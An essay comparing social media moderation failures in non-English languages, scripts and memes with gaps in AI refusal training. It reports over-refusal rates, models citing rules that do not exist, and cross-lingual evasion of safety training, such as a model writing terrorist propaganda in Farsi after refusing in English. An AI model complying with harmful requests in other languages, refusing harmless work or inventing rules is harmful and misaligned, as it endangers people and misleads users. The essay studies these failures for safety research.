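# What platform moderation of memes and non-English posts teaches about training AI models to refuse

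## How platforms block posts and how models learn to refuse

Content moderation is how a social media platform detects, reviews and removes posts that break its rules. Refusal training is the stage in building an AI language model that teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Both must handle threats and slurs written in any of several thousand languages, in two languages at once, in another language's alphabet, or as lettering on a photograph. Platforms have moderated posts since the mid-2000s, while chatbots reached a mass audience only in late 2022. Platforms have struggled with these forms for more than a decade, and outsiders have documented many of the failures. That record may help predict where refusal fails and which remedies are worth trying on models.

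Platforms, however, judge posts that people have already written. An assistant, meaning a language model that answers users' requests, is asked to write something new, and its reply is also its decision about whether to help. A platform's mistakes are often publicly visible, because a post stays up or comes down, while an assistant's usually happen in private conversations.

### What happens to a post

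Moderation starts from written rules. Facebook's Community Standards generally prohibit uncovered female nipples but make allowances for educational and medical images, so applying the rule requires knowing what a picture is for. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), users at first reported posts that they thought broke the rules, and staff then reviewed them one at a time. The earliest automatic tools looked for duplicates of known material. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms used some automation against copyright infringement as early as 2007, and publicly acknowledged large-scale use against child sexual abuse material from 2009.

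Classifiers extended automation to posts that nobody had seen before. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Meta, Facebook's parent company, explains in *How enforcement technology works* (2022) that its AI teams build general models that recognise objects in photographs or process text. Other teams turn these into specific models, each of which predicts whether a post breaks a particular rule. A separate enforcement system acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a human reviewer.

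The classifier gives each post a score, roughly the probability that it breaks the rule, and the company chooses the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, gives an example. Early in the Israel-Gaza conflict of 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for content from the region, and the system removed large numbers of posts that broke no rule. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs a classifier that better separates violations from innocent posts.

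Every additional language adds to the work. Nicholas and Bhatia report in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* that companies had generally trained a separate classifier for each language and each type of harm. In the five years before 2023, many switched to general language models that cover dozens of languages at once, and adapted them to moderation.

Meta also checks uploads against "banks" of images and videos that human reviewers have already ruled on, and applies the old ruling to any new upload that matches. This suits memes, because a popular one circulates in many near-identical copies and one ruling can settle them all, though a mistaken ruling then applies to every copy too. Memes are shared images, usually with added text, whose meaning depends on the combination of image and text and on cultural knowledge. Two that look alike can therefore differ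 in meaning, as Meta shows with a misleading image about public health. A screenshot of the image that includes a computer's menu bar looks slightly different but is just as misleading. An edited version looks almost the same as the original, but two changed words make its headline true. If the system accepts only very close matches, it misses the screenshot, but if it accepts looser ones, it removes the accurate version.

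Human reviewers handle posts that the software cannot settle and violations it has missed. Meta explains in *How review teams work* (2024) that each reviewer works through a queue, posts needing context go to someone with the right language and subject knowledge, and reviewers can escalate hard cases to policy specialists. In *Detecting violations*, Meta reports having over 15,000 reviewers, who work in more than 80 languages. Their decisions also help train the classifiers, so the classifiers get few corrections in languages with few reviewers.

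The last stage is appeal. The Oversight Board reports that in February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of them used a new option to explain what they had meant. Of those, one in three chose "it was a joke" and one in five said they were raising awareness. Some of these explanations will be excuses, but they give Meta information about intent that the post itself may not contain.

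Meta is now replacing parts of this pipeline with language models. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) announced systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, while keeping user reports, appeals and human decisions in the most serious cases. Later that year, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta says the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. But employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance badly, particularly outside English, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since the average can improve while some languages get worse. The change also affects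 the comparison with assistants, because much of the platform record comes from older classifiers and matching tools, while platforms and assistants increasingly run on the same kind of model.

### What happens to a request

An assistant begins as a model that predicts text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large collection of documents. The collection covers many languages in very unequal amounts, and even after filtering it includes material that could help someone do harm. At this stage the model may have the knowledge to answer a harmful request, and it does not reliably refuse.

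Developers can train a model on examples of when to refuse. They collect requests, write or generate the answer they want for each (a refusal for a harmful request, help for a harmless one), and adjust the model's weights to make that answer more probable. In preference training, each request instead comes with two answers, one marked as better. The better answer is the refusal if the request is harmful, and the helpful answer if the request only sounds dangerous. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which discourages the model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

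In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models using examples, examples with written reasoning, and preferences. They found that both the method and the data changed how the models compute a refusal. Whatever the method, the examples are mostly in English, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) note in *How I Aligned Your Model*. For other languages, developers rely heavily on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language appears in another without training in that second language.

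Large developers add training in which the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that this reasoning helps the company's models follow specific policies. The card's main safety measure is the "safe completion" rate, the share of responses that stay within those policies. Outright refusals and partial answers that leave out the dangerous details can both count as safe completions, so this rate is not interchangeable with a harmful refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

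Developers often add guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. They can stop a request before the assistant processes it or an answer before the user receives it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as the layers of its defence against misuse. The guard model is the layer most like a platform's classifier, and it can make the same two errors, blocking too much and missing harm. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, found that specialised guard models were worse than general-purpose language models at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, with the first error in some cases and the second in others. Published scores often cover only one layer. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so the results do not show how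 often the finished product fails.

The user receives an answer, a refusal or something in between. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found that some refusals were short and unexplained, while others cited law, policy or safety. Some models cited rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. A model's stated reason is therefore weak evidence about why it refused, and an outside tester often cannot tell whether the training data, the refusal training or a guard caused the refusal. Assistants usually offer nothing like a platform's appeal, so the user can either rephrase the request or give up.

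### One sentence in five forms

An input encoding is the form in which a meaning reaches a system: language, script, spelling, character codes, or text inside an image. Romanisation is writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script. Code-switching is mixing two or more languages in one conversation or sentence.

| Form | The sentence | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
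| English | The shop opens at nine. | 23 characters, all basic Latin |
| Hindi | दुकान नौ बजे खुलती है। | 22 characters, 18 of them Devanagari |
| Romanised Hindi | Dukaan nau baje khulti hai. | 27 Latin characters, with no single agreed spelling |
| Code-switched Hindi and English | Shop nau baje open hoti hai. | 28 Latin characters, with words from two languages |
| Text in an image | A photograph of a shop door with the English sentence painted on it | Pixels and no characters |

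Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, short strings from a fixed list, and replaces each with a number. Developers build the list from strings that are frequent in a sample of text, so common English words tend to get one token each, while words in scripts that are rare in the sample break into fragments. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. In the usual format, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character three, so the English sentence takes 23 bytes and the Hindi one 58. Romanised Hindi takes few bytes, but its spelling varies. People write the first word as *dukaan*, *dukan* or *dookan*, and each spelling can produce different tokens, none of which match those of the Devanagari word.

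A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, typically divides a picture into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that it processes together with the text tokens. Because any words in the picture arrive as pixels rather than characters, the model has to learn from training that certain arrangements of light and dark are words. A platform can instead extract the words with text-recognition software and pass them to a text classifier, but the classifier then doesn't receive the picture. This matters for memes because a caption and a picture may each be harmless alone but harmful together.

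Languages also differ in how much digital text exists for training, from high-resource languages with a lot to low-resource languages with little, but studies draw the line differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because developers seldom disclose what they trained on. Languages above 1% count as high-resource, and the study's ten include English, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Those between 0.1% and 1% count as medium, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Persian. Those below 0.1% count as low, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Nicholas and Bhatia, who also consider the quality of the text, place Persian with Bengali and Vietnamese among the lower-resource languages, and Tigrinya and Uyghur lower still. Some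 lower-resource languages have hundreds of millions of speakers, so resource level is a poor guide to how many people are affected.

### Two kinds of error, and an average that hides them

A platform under-enforces when it leaves up a post that breaks its rules, and over-enforces when it removes one that doesn't. Similarly, a model can comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Either error is easy to eliminate if you ignore the other. For example, a platform that deletes every post has no under-enforcement, and a model that refuses every request never complies with a harmful one.

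Developers therefore report the two together. For its model Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports both how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Neuwinger and colleagues designed their test data to compare the two. They blank out the phrases that make a request harmful, translate the rest, and fill the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. On these pairs, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave harmful help, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. That refusal rate may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

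Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not suit problems in which one class is far larger than the other, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

A model that barely understands a low-resource language can look safe in it. Many studies use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and some judges look only for harmful content. According to *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), such a judge gives a muddled or unusable answer the same mark as a real refusal.

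Averaging over languages can hide a failure even when the grading is sound. In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful requests, 900 in English and 100 in a low-resource language. The model refuses 95% of the English requests (855) and 44% of the others (44), so the overall refusal rate is 89.9%. That figure is correct for this mix of requests, but a speaker of the low-resource language can learn almost nothing from it. Of the 101 requests the model failed to refuse, 56 were in that language, although it made up only a tenth of the test. Weighting the two languages equally would lower the rate to 69.5%, which is still not close to the rate for either language.

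The Oversight Board has warned companies against judging moderation models by aggregated tests in which English is over-represented. European law partly requires platforms to report results by language. The European Commission says platforms should report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation under the Digital Services Act. Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy figures by the official languages of the member states, which do not include Amharic or Burmese. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of moderation under the Act, points out that platforms also don't have to report the language of the content they moderated.

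## Why platform failures might predict gaps in refusal

Failures in one system help to predict failures in another only if the same causes are at work in both. The case for thinking so here runs as follows:

1. Platforms' classifiers and assistants' refusal training both learn mostly from English examples.
2. Both label harm by rules that companies wrote in English.
3. Both then meet many inputs unlike those examples, such as a sentence in Amharic or in romanised Hindi, or a joke split between a picture and its caption.
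4. Systems that learn from examples tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike those examples.
5. Platforms did make more mistakes on these inputs.

Refusal will therefore probably fail more often on them too.

Other parts of safety work besides refusal training also rely on English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that their makers relied mainly on translation from English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages.

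The rules for what AI models should refuse come from the same places as the rules for platform moderation. According to Mustafa and Wu, the guard model PolyGuard applies one list of harms, from the industry consortium MLCommons, to 17 languages without checking that it fits them. IndoSafety, a benchmark written for Indonesia, has seven categories that the MLCommons list lacks, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Whether an assistant should refuse on those grounds is a political question, so a missing category is not always a mistake.

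### English associations in other languages

*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) made an early version of this argument about the multilingual language models that platforms were adopting. Critics had already blamed the platforms for leaving up incitement in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Google trained its multilingual model mBERT on 15.5 gigabytes of English text and as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba.

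Such a model works in Yoruba at all because it links words across languages. It may never have seen the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" together, but it can connect them if it has matched each to its English equivalent and seen the English words together. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that the model also carries over English associations, which can mislead it. The Basque word for "dove", *uso*, can be an insult, but a model that has matched it to the English word may associate it with peace. "Bangladeshi Muslim" is neutral in many languages, but in Assamese it can be a coded attack that casts local Muslims as foreigners.

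They describe three further problems. Developers fill gaps in the data with machine-translated text, which contains errors and phrasing that native speakers don't use. A model has limited capacity, so each added language can make it worse at others. Mistakes are also hard to trace. One of Google's toxicity classifiers flagged the Italian word *sfiga*, "bad luck", because two of the three training examples containing that string were hate speech. In a multilingual model, the same mistake could spread to the Turkish word for "unlucky", and a Turkish speaker would have little hope of tracing it to the Italian data.

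Nicholas and Bhatia were writing about content analysis, but they add that many of the shortcomings they describe also apply to text generation. In their article on low-resource moderation, they write that the focus on English in building language models "closely resembles" the way companies had distributed moderation capacity. They cite a case from OpenAI's testing in which a model refused to write terrorist recruitment propaganda in English but wrote it in Farsi. That is one case from 2023, and much of their other evidence concerns models far weaker than today's assistants. Training data is still imbalanced across languages, but newer models may no longer have such a poor grasp of many of them.

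### When ability arrives before refusal

Unlike the older classifiers, an assistant may learn to carry out requests in Swahili without learning to decline the harmful ones, because pretraining covers far more languages than refusal training. *Jailbroken* (2023) uses the term "mismatched generalisation" for cases where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover.

If this is right, the languages with the least text may not be the most dangerous. A model that can barely read a language gives muddled answers of little use, whereas one that reads it well but has seen few refusals in it can competently help with harmful requests. The risk would then be highest in languages with a moderate amount of text, and would shift towards languages with less text as models improve. However, models may not become capable in a language before they become safe in it. *The Multilingual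 Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that capability and safety both lag outside a small group of dominant languages.

### Where assistants differ from platforms

The best reason to doubt the analogy is that language models partly share their internal representations across languages. Companies used separate classifiers around 2018, so work on English hate speech did not improve moderation in Amharic. A language model trained to refuse a request in English might also refuse it in Amharic. Something similar happens with guard models. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained them on two to 12 languages and tested them on 20. Scores on languages absent from training were comparable to scores on the others, and much of the improvement came from increasing the number of training languages from two to four.

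A guard model only has to classify text, but an assistant also has to act on what it recognises. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found that the internal signal associated with refusal in English carried over only weakly to Twi, Hausa and Amharic in several small open models. Links between languages can also do harm, because the kind of link that might carry a refusal from English to Basque also gives *uso*, the Basque word for dove or pigeon, the association with peace that "dove" has in English.

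Assistants also understand much more than the classifiers of 2018 did. Nicholas and Bhatia describe early language models that might confuse "I just wish I was dead" with "omg I'm dead", which a current assistant should easily tell apart. Where platforms failed because their software missed slang or irony, assistants should fail less often. But where a model understands a harmful request and hasn't learned to decline it, better understanding makes the failure worse, because the model can give more useful help.

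Platforms also differ from assistants in that they judge speech to an audience, while assistants judge requests for help. A platform may therefore need to know who is speaking, about whom, and what has happened recently in the area. Instructions for making a weapon are about as dangerous in Assamese as in English, and recognising a request for them takes little local knowledge, so platform failures are a poor guide to gaps in refusing such requests. They are a better guide for requests to write propaganda or insults, where the assistant needs to know what the words would mean to readers.

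Privacy makes an assistant's task harder than a platform's. Writers can disguise a post only so far before their audience can't read it, whereas a request only has to be readable to the model. If the model refuses, the user can try again in another language without anyone else noticing.

### Scarce data or company priorities

People who accept that the gap exists disagree about its underlying cause, which affects which languages we should expect to do badly. Nicholas and Bhatia mainly blame the shortage of good text, which they explain as a free-rider problem. Every company would benefit from better Tigrinya data, but none could keep the benefit to itself, so none pays for it. They think modest funding for local research groups could start a cycle in which datasets attract researchers, who build more datasets.

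*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 specialists, argues that poor moderation of non-English posts stems from companies' choices and the design of standard tools, as well as from a lack of data. Companies hold large amounts of user text but restrict researchers' access to it, and they spend little on markets that earn them little. The paper cites a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, home to 10% of its users. It also argues that more data would not be enough, because the standard tools assume that languages work like English. In Quechua or Tamil, a single word can express what takes several words in English, and tokenisers that cut text by frequency often split such words in the wrong places.

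The two accounts overlap, since free-riding is itself a matter of company incentives. They are also hard to separate with evidence, because languages with little text usually have speakers with little money. The useful cases are those where text and company attention come apart:

- Mustafa and Wu report results from RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark, for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filter. The measure was F1, which combines the share of harmful text that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The filter scored 66.5% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 0.06% on Chinese. Chinese has abundant text, so scarcity can't explain the score.
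- Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 in English and five other languages. Safety training improved its behaviour slightly more in Thai than in English. Thai was the only one of the five that Meta officially supported in that model, although Chinese has far more text online.
- In a hate speech competition that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (0.85 against 0.81). Careful labelling may have made up for scarce data, since the Bodo annotators agreed with one another much more often. But the Bodo posts were also easier to classify, so this case is weak evidence.

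The first two cases favour company priorities as the explanation, at least for languages with a moderate amount of text. Cost is also a weaker excuse than it may seem. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour adapting one benchmark's material into 28 languages, and a large AI developer could easily afford those rates. For languages with hardly any written text, however, money cannot quickly produce enough text for pretraining, so scarcity probably still limits what a willing company can do.

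### Six predictions

If the analogy holds, it implies six things about language models, and each could turn out to be false.

1. **Refusal falls with language resources.** Aziz and colleagues found this in three small open models, which declined 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages they declined only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. It would count against the prediction if a model that gives useful answers in both Yoruba and English declined harmful requests equally often in each.

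2. **Refusal falls for mixed or romanised text.** Data-collection tools often mistake such text for English because of its Latin letters, as Shahid and colleagues report, which makes it hard to gather examples for training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) quotes a synthesis by Banerjee and colleagues that guardrails "weaken sharply" on low-resource and code-mixed inputs. But English words inside a mixed sentence might also help a model recognise harm. If refusal on mixed Hindi and English matched the rates for the same requests in each language alone, the prediction would fail for that pair.

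3. **Refusal falls when the meaning lies in image and text together.** Platforms have relied heavily on captions and transcripts to moderate pictures and video, and a model whose refusal training consisted mostly of written requests could have a similar weakness. Few benchmarks can test this across languages, since 34 of the 37 that Mustafa and Wu reviewed contain only text. The prediction would fail if models refused a request split between picture and caption as often as the same request written out. A model that simply misses the combined meaning may give a harmless reply, so testers also have to check that it understood.

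4. **Models and filters wrongly block harmless inputs in these forms.** Mustafa and Wu describe a test of filters that block text which a language model finds statistically surprising. These stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones. Refusal training may behave differently. If it has no effect in a language, harmless requests get through along with harmful ones, and Yoon and colleagues found that in some languages Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, looked undemanding for exactly this reason. But they also found many cases of what they call a double penalty, in which safety training protected users less than in English and also made answers to harmless questions less useful, often by leaving out detail without refusing. A fair test therefore needs languages in which the model does decline harmful requests. If it refuses harmless ones there no more often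 than in English, the prediction is wrong.

5. **English averages hide the gaps.** On RabakBench, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. Its developers had evaluated it only in English, where nothing would have warned them. Averages can also conceal a change in the type of error: one benchmark found that Anthropic's Claude gave harmful answers less often in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more oversensitive in both. The prediction would be wrong if developers' results by language mostly lay within a few points of the overall figure.

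6. **Remedies built on machine translation lose local meaning.** Translation can only carry over harms that someone first described in the source language. Mustafa and Wu found that machine translation produced 77% of PolyGuard's training data, and that the "cultural adaptation" in *CultureGuard* consisted of changes like replacing the US Social Security number with India's Aadhaar number while keeping the Western categories of harm. Rewording requests to suit local usage does not always weaken the signal for refusal, however. Oppong and colleagues found that it usually did in Hausa and Twi, but in one model the Amharic result went the other way. The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a model that trained on translated examples and then refused harmful requests written by native speakers as reliably as translated ones.

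## Case reports and official inquiries into platform failures

Much of what outsiders know about platform failures outside English began with single cases: a news investigation, a complaint from a suspended user, or an inquiry that the company paid for. These cases can show what caused a failure, such as an absent reviewer or a wrong entry in a database, and developers can then look for the same cause in an AI assistant. They are poor evidence of how often moderation fails, because people report mistakes without counting the correct decisions.

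### Myanmar: too few people who read Burmese

After Myanmar opened its telephone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and for many people Facebook was the only site they used. Posts attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread there. Some 700,000 Rohingya fled a military crackdown that began in 2017. In *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Reuters reported finding more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims. They were still on the site, some after six years, although activists had been warning the company since 2013.

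The simplest cause was that hardly anyone reviewing posts for Facebook could read Burmese. The early counts below come from Reuters, and the last is Facebook's own figure, which it gave to Frontier Myanmar for *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | No figure | No figure |
| 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | About 1.8 million |
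| June 2018 | About 60 at the main contractor | 18 million | About 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 18 million | About 180,000 |

Before 2015, most of the people who reviewed Burmese posts for Facebook spoke English. A person who worked at a contractor's office in Manila told Reuters that reviewers facing possible hate speech would reply, "I don't know the language," and leave Facebook to deal with it. The form for reporting a post was also in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak.

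Another case involved no language barrier. A user posted a photograph of an aid worker with a comment above it calling him a traitor to the nation, and others shared the post 229 times. Facebook rejected a complaint about it. After six weeks of further complaints, an employee explained that the complainant had reported the photograph and not the comment. The reviewer had judged only the photograph, which was harmless by itself.

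Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer in 2018 that the company's systems had detected and removed inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local organisations answered, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Volunteers had found the messages and passed them on to the company. Zuckerberg apologised. The case is a reason for caution when a company credits its software with detecting harmful content.

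### One visible word, several codes

Facebook's software had trouble with Burmese because people's text was encoded in two different ways. Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns a number to each character. Most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a typeface that assigns many of the same numbers to different characters. One common sign, which wraps around a consonant, has a single number in Unicode but eight in Zawgyi, one for each shape it can take. Two people can type what looks like the same word but send different numbers, so a filter that looks for one sequence can miss the other. A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that the fonts made it difficult to identify racial slurs.

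Meta's *Integrating autoconversion* describes how the company addressed the problem in stages. In 2018, it stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users and worked to prevent Zawgyi text from causing errors in its hate speech detection. In 2019, it added automatic conversion to Facebook and Messenger. Converting a post is fairly easy once the encoding is known, but many sequences of numbers make sense in both Unicode and Zawgyi. Meta therefore trained a model on public posts to learn how likely each sequence was in each encoding, and the model uses those likelihoods to guess the encoding of a new post. The method builds on a shared software library. *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018) explains that Google had needed a similar fix for its search engine.

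Font conversion is an unusually good fix for this failure because it changes the character codes but keeps the words, whereas translation has to choose new words and can lose meaning. The same encoding problem could arise in an assistant, since a model trained to refuse requests in Unicode Burmese would receive different tokens for the same requests in Zawgyi. Facebook may since have stopped converting fonts. A petition page run by Saw Aung Myin (2025) reported that the company had switched conversion off that summer, but the page is a weak source and describes what users see, not what the classifiers receive.

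### A rainbow, a chair and a bowl of soup

In August 2017, a user wrote a post in Burmese urging people to kill every "kalar" they saw in Myanmar. *Kalar* is a word for people of Indian origin that many people use as a slur against Muslims. Facebook's translation button turned the post into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An English-speaking reviewer who relied on that translation would have had no reason to remove the post.

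This famous mistranslation is weaker evidence about moderation than it seems. Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the bad translation does not show that the classifier misread the post. Facebook switched off the translation feature on 28 August 2018, about two weeks after the investigation appeared, according to a Reuters follow-up in The Fiji Times. This stopped the bad translations but did not affect the posts themselves.

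There is better evidence that translation was used in moderation elsewhere. Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a leaked document showing that Facebook machine-translated borderline posts so that English-speaking reviewers could rule on them. In one of the document's Mandarin examples, a phrase meaning roughly "go die" had become "Monkey". Lien and Vishwanath showed four such posts to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and the translations to English speakers in the United States, and the two groups differed significantly over whether the posts broke the rules. Four posts are too few to estimate an error rate, and the groups differed in country as well as language. But even a careful reviewer cannot recover a threat that the translation has dropped.

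Facebook had already made the opposite mistake in May 2017, when users found that it was taking down posts containing the word *kalar*. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists some ordinary words that contain the same string of characters: *kalar pae* (split pea), *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar oat* (camel) and *kalarkaar* (curtain). One man said Facebook had suspended him for a joke about eating bean soup while sitting in a chair, according to *Who Owns a Word?* from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, another man said he couldn't post for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word.

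A Facebook vice-president wrote that year that context matters in deciding whether a word is hate speech, but the removals ignored context. The ban also failed to clear the slur from the site. More than a year later, Reuters was still finding posts that called Muslims *kalar* dogs and urged people to destroy them, while Facebook had removed posts about chairs that contained the same word. A model that relied on suspicious words to decide when to refuse could make both errors, declining a recipe that contains such a word and answering a harmful request that doesn't.

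Facebook reported better results as it hired reviewers and improved detection in Burmese. It told Frontier Myanmar that in the third quarter of 2018 it had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. Facebook had become less dependent on complaints, but these percentages leave out hate speech that it didn't remove. A platform that removed only three of a hundred hateful posts would score 100% if it found all three itself.

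The gap may be that large. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* discusses a whistleblower's complaint to the US financial regulator. According to the complaint, Facebook said publicly that it proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified, but its internal estimates showed that it removed as little as 3% to 5% of all hate speech. Those estimates are not specific to Burmese. Someone outside the company has to run tests to learn what share of Burmese hate speech stays up, as in the 2026 audit in Myanmar covered in the next section.

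### Ethiopia, India and the languages nobody had covered

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents that showed reporters for the first time which languages the company's software did not handle. Reuters reported that October that in 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. War broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020. An Amharic system was running by July 2021, when it flagged a post that later came before the Oversight Board. By November 2021 Meta listed both languages among those it searched for hate speech.

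The classifiers arrived within about a year, but after the war had begun. According to Vice, Facebook had given Ethiopia its highest risk rating, so it was aware of the danger. Vice also described one hateful post that was still up months later with over 6,000 likes. *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*, a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the company should invest in local moderation instead of relying on global AI systems.

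India was Facebook's largest market by number of users. Lien and Vishwanath report that in 2019 its moderation algorithm covered four of the country's 22 official languages. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021), an Associated Press story based on Haugen's documents, reported that moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group because the company lacked reviewers and filters for Hindi and Bengali. Facebook said it had introduced hate speech classifiers in Hindi in 2018 and in Bengali in 2020. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can truthfully list a language as covered while its classifier misses most of what people write in it. A count of supported languages is therefore a poor measure of protection, and the same caution applies to the lists of languages that AI developers publish for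 their models.

Some gaps had nothing to do with AI. The same story reported that Facebook had not translated its pages on hate speech and misinformation into Dari and Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan, and had no collection of local slurs to build a filter from. In another case, engineers struggled to find reports from Filipino domestic workers abused by employers in the Middle East, because the system could not flag words in Tagalog.

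MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities* found that neither number of speakers nor Facebook's market share consistently explained which languages were neglected. This only loosely supports the view that company priorities mattered, since a language can have many speakers and still have little labelled text.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

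The most thorough official inquiry concerns an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, and the protests before it. Users complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting Palestinian posts, and Meta's Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which examined internal data and individual cases, interviewed staff and affected people, and published its findings in September 2022.

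BSR found that Meta both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew. Over-enforcement was greater in Arabic, even after adjusting for the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine, while under-enforcement was greater in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The company had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

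BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because Palestinian Arabic is less common and because the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers who often did not know the dialect or the local context. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect, and the classifiers would have learned their mistakes. A model trained to refuse could learn errors in the same way if the people or models that write its training examples misread a dialect.

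American law also contributed, because Meta has to comply with US rules against supporting designated terrorist organisations. Meta's own policy barred praise of such organisations even when they were acting as a government. Since Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break this rule in ordinary political talk, and the penalties were severe. Enforcement would have been just as uneven with a perfectly accurate classifier.

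One error came from a manual edit and involved no classifier. A worker at a contractor was updating a list of blocked hashtags from a US Treasury document that named the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search while people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, during a crisis in which police had entered the mosque. As with *kalar*, the string had both a forbidden and an ordinary meaning, but here a single entry affected everyone who searched for it.

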